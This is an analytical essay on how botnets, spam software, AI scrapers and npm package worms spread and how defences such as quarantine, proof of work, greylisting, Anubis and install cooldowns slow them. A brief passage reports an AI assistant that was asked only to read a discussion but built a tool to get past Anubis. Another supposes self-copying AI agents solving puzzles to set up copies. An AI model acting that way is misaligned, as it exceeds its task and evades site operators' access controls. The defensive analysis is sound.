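A one-off clean-up changes neither rate, so the model predicts that the botnet will return to its old size. Mozi, a later device botnet whose infected devices spread the malware without a central server, provides a partial test. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) followed Mozi and a similar botnet, Hajime, for eight months and found that gains and losses almost cancelled out, with an average net loss of 1.3 devices a day for Mozi and 11.5 for Hajime. The paper suggests that either new infections replaced devices that owners had cleaned, or the same devices kept rebooting and being reinfected. More than half of the infected devices stayed the same throughout, which fits the second explanation better.

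In late 2023 someone, possibly Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, sent an update that shut down the malware on infected devices. Many observers called it a complete takedown. Nearly two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found about 12,500 infected devices a day (*MoZombie*), although nobody was maintaining the botnet. Earlier studies had counted between 10,000 and 20,000. Those studies used different methods, and the new measurements began too late to show how far the numbers had dropped, so it is unclear how much of the present population regrew and how much survived the update. Either way, Mozi persisted by exploiting old flaws that owners and manufacturers had never fixed.

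Mirai shrank when people changed the devices or the networks around them. It peaked at 600,000 infected devices at the end of November 2016, driven by a variant that exploited a flaw in home routers. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers owned many of these routers, soon repaired them through automatic updates. By late February 2017, about 100,000 infected devices remained. A few networks accounted for much of the longer decline, including Telefónica Colombia, where infections fell by 98.5%. Antonakakis and colleagues took this as a sign that some operators had acted against Mirai.

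### Limits on login attempts

The seventh device in Çetin and colleagues' laboratory, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours. After one failed login it refused all further logins for 30 minutes, so Mirai's constant wrong guesses kept it locked.

A lock like this allows at most 48 guesses a day. If every guess were a random pick from Mirai's list, and the camera's login were on it, the camera would be infected after about 31 hours on average, and almost certainly within a week. The lock only delays infection, but the delay makes reboots far more useful. With a daily reboot, the camera would be clean about 70% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the unprotected devices. However, the owner can't log in during the lock either.

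The effect of a cap on guesses depends on the password. Login rules for government services from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cap consecutive failed attempts at 100, according to the software vendor Optro. Optro says most organisations set a much lower limit and add growing delays. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) are stricter about a PIN that unlocks a security device, which must stop working after at most ten consecutive failures. The usual limit for fingerprints and other body measurements is five failures, after which each further attempt requires a wait of at least 30 seconds, up to a total of 50.

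A hundred attempts are enough to try Mirai's whole list, but they would find a random password of eight lower-case letters only about once in two billion cases. The cap counts consecutive failures, so a successful login by the owner resets the count. An attacker could therefore make 99 guesses a day on an account that somebody uses daily, but after a year the chance of finding the random password would still be about one in six million.

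A limit can also fail when it counts failures by source address, as many systems do. This method works against a single persistent attacker, but decoy devices set up by Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 80,000 connection attempts from 54,000 addresses in four months. That is about 1.5 attempts per address, so a limit on each address would have had little effect. Some of those addresses probably belonged to the same device at different times, since home connections often change address, which makes counting by address even less useful.

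Counting failures on the device or account under attack, as the camera did, avoids this problem. But it can't stop a botnet that tries only one common password on each of millions of devices, because no device records more than one failure.

Unlike Williamson's throttle, a login limit protects the device that has it, so the buyer has a reason to want one. But manufacturers decide whether to include it, and they could protect devices better by giving each one its own random password. Antonakakis and colleagues called this a first step and expected attackers to turn to software flaws instead, as the router variant already had. Default passwords are still common, and Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, written nearly ten years after Mirai, describes them as widely exploited.

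### Quarantine by the internet provider

Internet providers can act on infected devices without waiting for manufacturers. More than 87% of the Mirai-infected addresses that Çetin and colleagues recorded worldwide were in consumer broadband networks. The researchers worked with a European provider with several million customers that could quarantine an infected customer's connection. The customer could then reach only 41 approved sites, including webmail, online banking and clean-up tools, and any other page led to a notice about the infection. Customers could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form describing what they had done. They lost this option after two further quarantines within 30 days. Anyone who did nothing got their connection back after 30 days.

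From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to quarantine, an email with the same advice, or no notice for 14 days. They had previously observed 97 customers whom the provider quarantined with a less clearly written notice.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, clearer notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
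| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, older notice (not randomised) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |

The researchers counted a customer as clean only if no infection reappeared during the following 21 days. The groups were small, but the difference between quarantine and no notice was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Email had no measurable effect, and in interviews only half of the emailed customers remembered receiving the message.

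Most infections disappeared without any notice to the customer, probably in part because people switch devices off. Only 58% of the provider's business customers, who also got no notice, were clean after 14 days. This supports the explanation, since businesses are more likely to leave their equipment running.

The low reinfection rate is harder to explain. Only five of the 97 customers in the earlier group were reinfected in the next five months, although exposed devices in the laboratory were infected within minutes. About 40% of quarantined customers reported disconnecting a device, compared with 7.5% of those who received an email, and others may have closed openings in their router by resetting it. But most customers who received no notice also stayed clean for at least three weeks. Many of their devices may have been open to the internet only briefly, since 37% of the infections in that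 group vanished within an hour. Çetin and colleagues considered several such explanations and found none satisfactory.

If quarantine only shortens a typical infection from 66 hours to 26, the steady infected share in the simple model falls only from about 98% to 95%. Quarantine can do much more if it also leads people to disconnect or secure their devices, because the botnet then has fewer targets. While it lasts, quarantine also stops a device from infecting others, as the throttle's cut-off does, but malware on the device can't turn quarantine off.

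Quarantine was still useful when customers could release themselves. In a study of 1,208 customers with all kinds of malware, Çetin, Altena and colleagues found that 71% of those who released themselves had removed the infection during their first quarantine.

Coverage was a bigger weakness, because the provider relied on an outside list that contained only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers saw in their own monitoring. Providers also pay for quarantine while much of the benefit goes to other networks, and they risk annoying customers. Of the 97 customers in the earlier group, 18 complained that they couldn't work and five threatened to cancel.

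### Takedowns of TV box botnets

Several of the largest recent botnets run on cheap Android TV boxes. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, traces one of them, Kimwolf, to the operators of Aisuru, a botnet of other household devices that had been active since August 2024. The operators turned to TV boxes around August 2025. By January 2026 Kimwolf had taken over more than two million boxes, according to ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026). CyberInsider reported that on 4 December 2025 alone, 1.83 million IP addresses contacted a Kimwolf control address that XLab researchers had taken over.

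Kimwolf reached many boxes through services that rent out home internet connections, which let it into networks that ordinary scanning can't reach. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Benjamin Brundage of the security company Synthient bought several of the affected models and found that nearly all came with a remote debugging feature switched on. The feature required no password, so a limit on failed logins would not have blocked access through it.

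Takedowns of Kimwolf removed the servers that control the infected boxes but left the malware on the boxes. The network company Lumen disrupted more than 550 of these servers, and Hive Security, a security blog, says the botnet recovered in days. The blog is much too weak a source for a growth rate. The recovery time also measures how quickly the operators regained control, which they could do without infecting any new boxes.

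The operators also adapted. On 3 February 2026, Unit 42 found a new version that the developers had changed in response to takedowns the previous December. Authorities seized Kimwolf's infrastructure in March, and an arrest followed in May. But *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reported in August that the new version had been running since February and looked up its control servers through the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that no single company can take down.

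Taking down servers would do more lasting damage to a botnet like the original Mirai. Without them, it could not make new copies, and ordinary reboots would remove most of the existing ones. In the study by Çetin and colleagues, three quarters of the customers who got no notice were clean within two weeks, even while Mirai was still spreading.

In XCPE, another TV box botnet, a reboot instead reinstalled malware that the owner had uninstalled, according to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026). The malware came in the firmware, the software that the manufacturer builds into the device. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) says the manufacturer, Videostrong, developed and ran the botnet for profit. Google and its partners took down the control servers in late October 2026. This cut off 1.3 million boxes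 and probably more than ten million other infected devices, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

No limit on copying could have slowed this botnet's growth through sales, because the number of preinfected boxes depends on how many the manufacturer sells and how long people keep them. Google's decision to bar Videostrong from making certified Android devices therefore does more to prevent new infections than the loss of the servers does, but it doesn't cover uncertified boxes like those Kimwolf infected.

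BadBox 2.0 also comes preinstalled on many TV boxes. According to Udinmwen's *A new malware network is generating 40 billion fake ad requests* (2026), it was back in November 2026 and generating 40 billion fake advertising requests a day. That figure does not show how many boxes were infected. Attackers can also take over infected boxes without the malware copying itself. Krebs on Security's *Who Operates the Badbox 2.0 Botnet?* (2026) reported that in January, Kimwolf's operators shared a screenshot indicating that they had broken into BadBox's control panel. Such access could give them millions of infected boxes at once.

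## Charging computation or time for each request: email and web checks

Spammers and people who scrape websites in bulk send much of their traffic through other people's infected computers and TV boxes. Mail servers and websites can't clean those devices, but they can require computation or a delay before serving a request. With proof of work, the requesting device must first solve a computational puzzle. Greylisting delays mail from unknown senders by rejecting the first attempt and accepting a later one.

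### How proof of work works

The idea comes from *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992), which proposed that every sender compute a "moderately hard, but not intractable" function before a message could go through. One candidate was finding a square root modulo a large prime, which takes the sender many multiplications but takes the recipient only one to check.

Adam Back independently invented a simpler puzzle, Hashcash, in 1997. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number that looks random. The sender solves the puzzle as follows:

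1. Write a line of text with the recipient's address, the date and a counter.
2. Compute the hash of that line.
3. If the hash doesn't begin with n zero bits, change the counter and try again.
4. Send the successful line along with the message.

Each try has a 1 in 2^n chance of succeeding, so the sender needs 2^n tries on average, while the recipient checks the answer with a single hash. The address and date tie the answer to one recipient and one period, and the recipient rejects any answer already received.

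With n = 20, solving the puzzle takes about a million tries on average, or half a second on a small rented server that computes two million hashes a second. A commenter in the forum thread *Why are anime catgirls blocking my access to the Linux kernel?* priced an hour of server time at one cent, so each puzzle costs about 0.00014 cents. A spammer with one such server would need almost six days and $1.40 to send a million messages, and the recipients' servers could check all of them in half a second. Each extra bit doubles the time and cost, so with n = 30 a message takes about eight and a half minutes and costs 0.14 cents.

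These are averages, and the actual time varies widely with luck. About one puzzle in twenty takes more than three times the average, so a puzzle that delays people by ten seconds on average will sometimes delay them by more than half a minute.

### Why no single price worked for email

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton asked how hard the puzzle would have to be if every email carried one. They estimated that people sent 25 billion legitimate emails a day in mid-2004 and spammers sent 47 billion. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists.

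Laurie and Clayton first considered a spammer who buys computers. Each computer costs up to a dollar a day for hardware, electricity and connection, and the spammer wants to earn another dollar from it. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per message, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return if puzzles made spam scarce. About 0.003% of spam messages led to a sale, so an advertiser would pay $33 per sale at that price, less than the $50 a mortgage lead was worth. The spammer could then cover the costs and earn the extra dollar by sending 2,000 messages a day from each computer. To limit each computer to that number, each puzzle must take 43 seconds.

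Most spammers didn't need to buy computers, because they could use hijacked ones. Laurie and Clayton assumed there were a million of these. Cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require limiting each hijacked computer to 250 messages a day, or one every 346 seconds.

They then compared both limits with one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer uses a million hijacked computers |
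|---|---|---|
| Time per message | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Messages per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Margin over average honest use | 8 times | 4 times |
| Customers above the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers above the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because many people turn on their computers only shortly before sending mail, while a spammer's computers run all night.

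A puzzle that took a fast desktop computer ten seconds could take a handheld one over an hour. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor (2003) narrowed this gap in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* with a puzzle whose solving time depends mainly on a computer's memory. A cheap television box took only about four times as long to solve it as a workstation did. Laurie and Clayton divided the first margin by four to account for this difference, which reduced it from 33 to about 8.

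The puzzle limits how fast a spammer can send email from hijacked computers, but it costs the spammer little because the owners pay for the hardware and electricity. The limit applies to each computer, so it weakens as the spammer acquires more of them. Laurie and Clayton estimated from one provider's records that the email worm MyDoom might have infected three million machines in January 2004. To keep that many machines to the same total, the puzzle would have to limit each one to 83 messages a day, not far above the average of 60 for legitimate use. Owners would be unlikely to notice the stolen computing time, because the puzzle-solving could run at low priority in the background.

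The 346-second puzzle wouldn't have stopped an email worm. An infected computer could still send about 250 messages a day, more than the 144 allowed by the email throttle described earlier. If one recipient in fifty opened the attachment, each infected computer would infect five others a day.

### Letting the price depend on the sender

Back objected that the calculation left out schemes that require proof of work only for the first message to a new contact. Like Williamson's throttle, these would burden spammers much more than ordinary users, who mostly write to people they know. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, answered that the calculation was meant to test proof of work on its own, and that such additions brought a lot of complexity.

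Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, kept the puzzle but varied its difficulty with the sender's reputation. In the simpler of their two designs, a new internet address must spend 350 seconds of computation on each message. After 14 consecutive messages that the spam filter doesn't flag, the requirement drops to 10 seconds. One flagged message raises it back to 350 seconds for the next 14. They gave new addresses the harder puzzle because, according to a mail security company, more than 95% of mail from previously unseen addresses was spam or otherwise malicious.

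The simulation assumed a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest mail. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message, compared with 52 seconds for honest senders.

A short formula comes close to both numbers. If the filter flags a share f of a sender's messages, the chance that none of the last 14 was flagged is (1 − f)^14, so the average computing time per message is about 350 − 340(1 − f)^14 seconds. A filter that caught only one spam message in five would still keep the spammer's average at 335 seconds, so the scheme needs far less than the assumed 99% detection rate. The assumed 1% false-positive rate matters much more. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of honest senders' mail, they would need 184 seconds of computing per message on average. Even at 1%, somebody who sends 60 messages a day would have a message flagged every couple of days and then need 80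 minutes of computing for the next 14.

The filter also has to react quickly. A spammer who hijacks a computer in good standing only has to do the smaller computation for each message until the filter flags something. If that takes a day, the computer can send 8,640 messages in that time instead of 250, and afterwards the owner's own messages also require the larger computation.

The bigger problem is that the filter Liu and Camp assume would remove most spam without the puzzle. Catching 99% of the spam of 2004 would have left 470 million spam messages a day, equal to about 1.9% of legitimate mail and close to Laurie and Clayton's 1% target. The puzzle would reduce spam further and spare mail servers some traffic, but every newcomer would have to spend almost six minutes on each early message. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes requiring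 a puzzle only for messages that a filter has flagged as suspicious. That spares most newcomers, but it still depends on the filter.

### Greylisting: asking the sender to come back later

A mail server with greylisting checks whether it has a record of the same combination of sender, sending computer and recipient. If it doesn't, it replies with a temporary error. Ordinary mail software keeps the message and tries again later. Once a set time has passed, often 300 seconds, the server accepts the next attempt and records the sender. Much spam software never tries again, because it is designed more for volume than for delivering any single message.

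John Levine had used greylisting for almost a decade when he wrote the second part of CircleID's *Greylisting Still Works*. He reported that about two thirds of new addresses never retried successfully, even though spammers had long known about the method.

For *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*, Pagani, De Astis and colleagues ran real spam software against a test server in 2015. Their 11 samples came from malware families that had sent 93% of botnet spam and about 70% of all spam the year before. They also tested nolisting, in which a domain's owner lists a machine that doesn't work as its first mail server and the working one second.

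| Malware family | Share of botnet spam in 2014 | Greylisting | Nolisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutwail | 47% | blocked all | blocked none |
| Kelihos | 36% | blocked none | blocked all |
| Darkmailer (two versions) | 10% | blocked all | blocked none |

Twelve years after greylisting appeared, it could still stop the malware families behind more than 40% of the world's spam. Each family could get around either greylisting or the other method, but not both.

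Greylisting did not stop Kelihos, spam software that retries rejected messages. Kelihos waited at least 300 seconds before a second attempt, even when the server would have accepted one after five seconds, probably because its developers had designed it for the common setting. When Pagani and colleagues raised the wait to six hours, Kelihos kept retrying and eventually delivered its messages. The longer wait only postponed the spam, just as a fixed delay leaves a worm's reproduction number unchanged. Software that never retries fails however short the wait is, so the researchers recommended a very short one.

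Supporters of greylisting argue that the delay also gives the maintainers of blocklists, the shared lists of known spam sources, time to add the sender. This is the only way a delay can stop a sender that retries, and it works only if someone identifies the sender within minutes.

Legitimate mail often waited longer than the server required. A university department's server required a 300-second wait, but only half of the delayed messages arrived within ten minutes, and some took more than 50 minutes. The server's logs mix legitimate mail with spam, so Pagani and colleagues also sent messages from ten webmail services to a server with a six-hour wait. Two services stopped retrying before the wait ended, one after half an hour. Five sent their retries from several internet addresses, so the server could treat a retry as mail from a new sender. Administrators therefore have to exempt the large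 webmail services, which means greylisting doesn't stop spam sent from accounts on those services.

### Anubis and the AI scrapers

Hashcash never became a common requirement for email, but the same idea was later used on the web. Xe Iaso, a software developer, wrote Anubis after Amazon's scraper overloaded Iaso's code server, and announced the program in January 2025 in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*.

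Anubis sits in front of a website and examines requests that appear to come from a browser. It adds suspicion points for oddities, such as a supposed Chrome browser that omits information Chrome normally sends. Suspicious visitors get a page with a Hashcash-style puzzle, which the browser solves using JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. A browser that solves the puzzle receives a cookie, a small file that lets it in for a week by default. Iaso exempted the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages.

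The site's owner sets the difficulty as a number of leading zeros in base 16, so each additional zero makes the puzzle 16 times harder. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, estimated that a purpose-built program can compute 50 million hashes a second, compared with half a million for JavaScript in a browser. The last row of the table extends those estimates.

| Difficulty | Average tries | Purpose-built program | Browser |
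|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (default) | 65,536 | 1.3 milliseconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 5 | about 1 million | 21 milliseconds | 2.1 seconds |
| 6 | about 17 million | 0.34 seconds | 34 seconds |

Loading the puzzle page and reloading the site add to the wait. Zakaria puts the delay that people notice at 1 to 5 seconds for difficulty 4 and 5 to 15 seconds for difficulty 5.

Sites adopted Anubis quickly. In April 2025 the administrator of kernel.org, which hosts the Linux kernel's code and mailing lists, announced that it would use proof of work because the alternatives were worse. The administrator, whose account is named Ryabitsev-Prime, thanked the developers when the check went live. The encyclopedia article *Anubis (software)* lists an account by fabulous.systems titled *The Day Anubis Saved Our Websites From a DDoS Attack* (a DDoS attack is a flood of traffic from many machines). According to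 Scrappey, a company that sells scraping tools, the code-hosting service Codeberg credited Anubis with blocking most scraping for several months. These are administrators' impressions, not controlled comparisons, but an administrator can easily tell whether an overloaded server has recovered.

### What the puzzles cost a scraper

In *Anubis* (August 2025), the security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated what the puzzles would cost an AI company. Ormandy used the project's 11,508 stars on the code site GitHub as a stand-in for the number of protected websites. Solving one puzzle per site per week at the default difficulty would take 11,508 × 2^16 hashes. The smallest server in Google's free tier computed about 2^21 hashes a second, so it could solve a week's puzzles for every site in about six minutes, at a cost Ormandy put at approximately zero.

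This assumes that a scraper needs only one cookie per site, but many scrapers spread their requests over huge numbers of home connections. Symbiote, who runs a website, reported on a forum that more than a million requests had come from over 500,000 addresses, apparently those of hacked computers. Another user pointed out that a scraper with that many addresses would need 500,000 solutions per site, which would take 4.3 hours of computing for one site and 50,000 hours for all 11,508 of Ormandy's. At one cent an hour, that would still cost only about four cents for one site and $500 for all of them.

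Iaso said in an interview with Open Source Security (2026) that some scrapers run a real browser but don't keep cookies, so they solve a new puzzle for every page. If each page occupied a server for five seconds, a million pages would cost about $14. If an AI agent had to read a thousand protected pages to set up each new copy of itself, it could solve the puzzles for one copy in half a minute on Ormandy's free server.

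Puzzles also suit scraping poorly because a scraper gets a page nearly every time it solves one. In the forum discussion of flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis*, Thomas Ptacek argued that puzzles suit password checks and spam because attackers there make millions of fruitless attempts for each success. In the growth model, the cost of a success is the cost of one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts needed. At a spam response rate of 0.003%, a sale takes about 33,000 messages, so a price of 0.1 cents per message becomes about $33 per sale. A scraper needs only about one attempt per page, so its cost per success is barely multiplied.

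Making the puzzle hard enough to deter scrapers would drive away human visitors first. If a server costs one cent an hour, the puzzle would have to occupy it for six minutes to cost a scraper 0.1 cents per page. A browser that is a hundred times slower would need ten hours. Visitors need to solve the puzzle only once a week, but few people would wait even six minutes to read a web page.

### Why Anubis worked anyway

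If the puzzles cost so little, something else must have brought the relief that sites reported. Iaso told Open Source Security that the puzzle had mattered less than expected, because any barrier confuses badly written scrapers and makes them give up. Most of them don't run JavaScript, so they never start the puzzle and its difficulty doesn't matter. A commenter in the forum thread that gave the price of server time suspected that delaying each response by three seconds would work as well. That only partly fits Iaso's explanation, because a scraper that can't run JavaScript can still wait three seconds.

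This kind of barrier works until somebody builds scrapers that can solve the puzzles. In July 2025 the news site LWN noted that Anubis might not stay effective, according to another copy of *Anubis (software)*. A month later Codeberg reported that many AI scrapers could now solve Anubis's puzzles.

At kernel.org, the administrator began with puzzles of difficulty 4, and somebody replying to Ryabitsev-Prime warned against going above 5. Ryabitsev-Prime later found evidence that bots were solving puzzles of difficulty 5, and wrote that at 6 only extremely patient people could use the site. The scrapers route their traffic through TV sets, but others in the discussion thought that the sets probably only pass on the traffic and that a central server solves the puzzles. If so, the sets' weak hardware doesn't slow down the solving.

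Some sites raised the difficulty anyway. In August 2026 the forum user semiquaver wrote that a mailing-list site of the video software project FFmpeg had moved to difficulty 6, which took a new iPhone about three minutes. Semiquaver used an AI tool to build a dedicated program in about ten minutes, and it ran about 2,000 times faster on the same phone. A higher setting slows visitors with old phones the most. People whose browsers don't run JavaScript can't get in at any difficulty, which LWN gave as one reason for not using Anubis.

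Iaso, who publishes Anubis under the name Techaro, has never presented the puzzle as a complete defence. The puzzle page, *Making sure you're not a bot!*, calls Anubis a compromise and a "good enough" placeholder, meant to allow time to develop better ways of recognising automated browsers. As recognition improves, fewer ordinary visitors should see a puzzle.

Iaso has also worked on a puzzle that is harder to speed up. In September 2026, Iaso announced in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* that the next version would let administrators choose a puzzle that needs a lot of memory, and expected it to defeat the fast solvers that people build with AI tools. The memory-bound email puzzles of 2003 relied on the same reasoning. If the new puzzle cut the speed gap between servers and browsers from a hundredfold to fourfold, as in those puzzles, a site could make scrapers spend 25 times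 as much computing time without making visitors wait longer. But a puzzle that takes a browser two seconds would then take a server half a second, and solving a million of them would still cost only about $1.40. The new puzzle also needs a browser feature that some people switch off, and Iaso wrote in *I hate compilers* about not wanting to lock those visitors out.

### Careless and determined senders

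Most of what greylisting and Anubis blocked failed because the software lacked a feature. Cutwail didn't retry, and the common scrapers didn't run JavaScript. In the growth model, a missing feature sets the chance that an attempt succeeds to zero, however much computing power or time is available. Once the developer adds the feature, every copy of the software gets it, and the check imposes only a delay of a few minutes or a cost of a fraction of a cent. Making the check stricter then mainly hurts honest users, as kernel.org found at difficulty 6.

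Even a weak check may be useful, because careless software can still make up most of the load for years. A check that turns away nine scrapers out of ten saves a server from overload. Blocking nine out of ten copies of a worm or self-copying agent is much less useful, because the copies that get through can replace the blocked ones.

AI tools also make it quicker to add a missing feature. Kelihos's developers had to write their own retry routine. Zakaria asked an AI assistant only to read a discussion on kernel.org, but the assistant ran into Anubis and built a tool to get past it.

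## Waiting before installing new code: the npm package worms

When a sender retries, greylisting stops it only if somebody identifies the spam during the wait. Programmers have begun to use a similar delay against worms that spread through public code libraries. They wait before installing a new release, since researchers usually find an infected one within hours.

GitHub's npm is the largest library of JavaScript packages, which are pieces of ready-made code that programmers build into their own software. Most packages rely on others, so installing one can bring in hundreds. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Package managers need to cool down* that a new version becomes available worldwide within seconds of publication, and that automatic update tools can add it to other projects before a person has seen it.

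### Shai-Hulud and its successors

The worm Shai-Hulud appeared in September 2025, starting with the package @ctrl/tinycolor, according to CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025). When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for login credentials. NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) reports that it then logged in to npm as that developer and added its own code to the developer's packages. Anyone who installed the new versions could be infected in the same way.

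Unlike Code Red, which scanned for vulnerable machines, Shai-Hulud spread when developers installed infected packages. Its speed therefore depended partly on how soon developers and automated build systems installed new versions, and package managers can control that timing.

Early counts of infected packages varied. CSA Singapore reported over 180 on 23 September, while *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reported over 500. GitHub removed 500 packages and blocked others that carried signs of the worm, according to Petri's *GitHub Announces New Security Updates to Block NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. Berrueta's *Shai Hulud Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that a second wave began on 24 November, shortly before npm's deadline for revoking old publishing credentials.

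Related worms followed in 2026. Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm* gives the timing of a May attack on the TanStack packages. Likhith's *ChainDrop npm Worm* (2026), written for the security company StepSecurity, reconstructs an outbreak in August.

| Outbreak | Began | Infected packages | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud | September 2025 | over 500 | several days |
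| Second wave | 24 November 2025 | about 800 | about a day |
| TanStack | 11 May 2026 | 42 | 6 minutes |
| ChainDrop | 4 August 2026 | 444 | under 4 hours |

The ChainDrop count comes from the first day. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* reports that another security company, Aikido, later counted at least 868 packages. The companies also disagree about the number of versions. Aikido counted about 1,380 and StepSecurity counted 2,212.

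Package counts exaggerate how fast these worms spread from one victim to the next, because one stolen credential can give a worm access to dozens of packages. The 42 TanStack packages all belonged to one project. ChainDrop went from one package to 444 in three hours and 45 minutes, doubling every 26 minutes, but 141 of those packages were named after a single company, ServiceTitan. The worm reached a little over a dozen organisations in that time, so the number of affected organisations doubled about once an hour.

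Smaller incidents continued into the autumn. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September Aikido found a previously documented Shai-Hulud program in four new npm releases. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 8 October a worm infected a version of the tensorlake package, which npm then withdrew.

### Why this delay can end an outbreak

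In September 2025 pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, added a setting called minimum release age. If a user sets it to seven days, pnpm installs the newest version of a package that is at least a week old. The rule also covers the other packages that the package depends on. Seth Larson, who suggested Nesbitt's survey of such settings, wanted these settings to bring response times "back into the realm of human intervention".

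An infected version is publicly visible during the waiting period, so npm can withdraw it before anyone who waits has installed it. A withdrawn version makes no further copies. The wait can therefore lower the worm's reproduction number as well as slow its spread, whereas a fixed delay alone would only slow it.

According to Likhith, the attacker behind the ChainDrop worm released an infected version of keyv, a package with more than 150 million downloads a week, at 09:35 UTC. Three minutes later the worm had published itself in another developer's package. The first public warning came at 10:17, and npm began removing infected versions at 10:39. Keyv was back to a safe version at around 11:15, after about 100 minutes, so a developer who waited a day before installing new versions would never have received the infected one. At 18:10, npm was still offering infected versions of two other publishers'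 packages as the latest, more than seven hours after the worm had reached them.

Suppose a worm has a reproduction number of ten when nobody waits, and each infected version has a constant hourly chance of being withdrawn. If everybody waits, the reproduction number is ten times the share of infected versions still available when the wait ends.

| Wait | Withdrawn after 6 hours on average | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
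|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.18 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Three days | under 0.001 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| One week | under 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.97 |

A one-day wait is more than enough against a worm that researchers find as quickly as they found ChainDrop. If a worm takes a day to find, a one-day wait only slows its spread, but a three-day wait is enough to end it.

If only some people wait, the worm can still spread among the rest. With a reproduction number of ten, it stops growing once the wait covers 90% of installations, the same threshold as for a limit on outgoing copies. But developers have a much stronger reason to wait than users had to install Williamson's throttle, which protected other people's machines, because waiting protects a developer even if nobody else does it.

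### How long malicious versions have lasted

The security engineer William Woodruff argued for these delays in November 2025, calling them "dependency cooldowns". According to Nesbitt, Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that the malicious code was available for less than a week in eight of them. Anyone who waited seven days before installing new code would have avoided those eight attacks.

Even if these ten cases were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 also found that a wait could have filtered out the majority. One example is axios, a package with over 100 million weekly downloads that attackers hijacked in March 2026. ReversingLabs notes that researchers flagged it in about three hours.

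A malicious package can still do great harm in a few hours. In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages, which npm withdrew after roughly two hours. People download those packages more than two billion times a week, or about 24 million times in two hours, although many of those downloads would have been older, safe versions.

Both reviews can include only attacks that somebody discovered, so they probably overstate how quickly people find malicious code. Their results also describe whole attacks, not individual copies. All copies of a worm usually carry much the same code, so once researchers recognise one, they can look for the others. An 80% success rate therefore means that a one-week wait would stop about eight worms in ten almost completely and only delay the other two, not that every outbreak would lose 80% of its copies.

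### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that waiting works only because other people install the new version first and get hacked. If they are the ones who raise the alarm, a wait that everybody adopts will delay the alarm as long as it delays the infections. In *On dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) was also unconvinced, and accepted only that the delays were easy to set up.

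Defenders of the wait answer that most malicious releases can be found without anyone being harmed first. Security companies scan new releases automatically, and maintainers may notice a release they didn't make. StepSecurity's scanner flagged ChainDrop releases within minutes of publication. GitHub's database gained more than 6,500 notices about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026. Many of those packages probably had few users, which suggests that scanners find a good deal of malware without reports from victims.

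In the growth model, if the reproduction number is ten and everyone waits a week before installing new versions, scanners and maintainers must get a bad version withdrawn within 73 hours on average. With a one-day wait, the limit is about ten hours. The reported time of minutes is well within either limit, but it comes from a company that sells scanning and concerns an outbreak that the company caught. Datadog, another security company, says that such tools can detect malware only when they have rules for the particular signs an attacker leaves. The infected releases of September 2026 got past npm's own scanning even though researchers already knew of the program inside them.

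Past attacks can't show whether waiting would still work if everyone did it, because many people were still installing new versions immediately. Paterson is right that a universal wait would remove some warning signs, especially for malware that does nothing suspicious until it is in real use. The objection seems much weaker for worms as conspicuous as ChainDrop.

Several proposals would make the arrangement fairer. *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* favours releasing each version to a gradually growing share of users. If only 1% of installations could use a version on its first day, each infection by a worm with a reproduction number of ten would lead to an average of 0.1 new infections at that stage. Different people would bear the risk each time. One participant in the discussion of that proposal imagined a library that shows new releases only to security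 scanners until they approve them.

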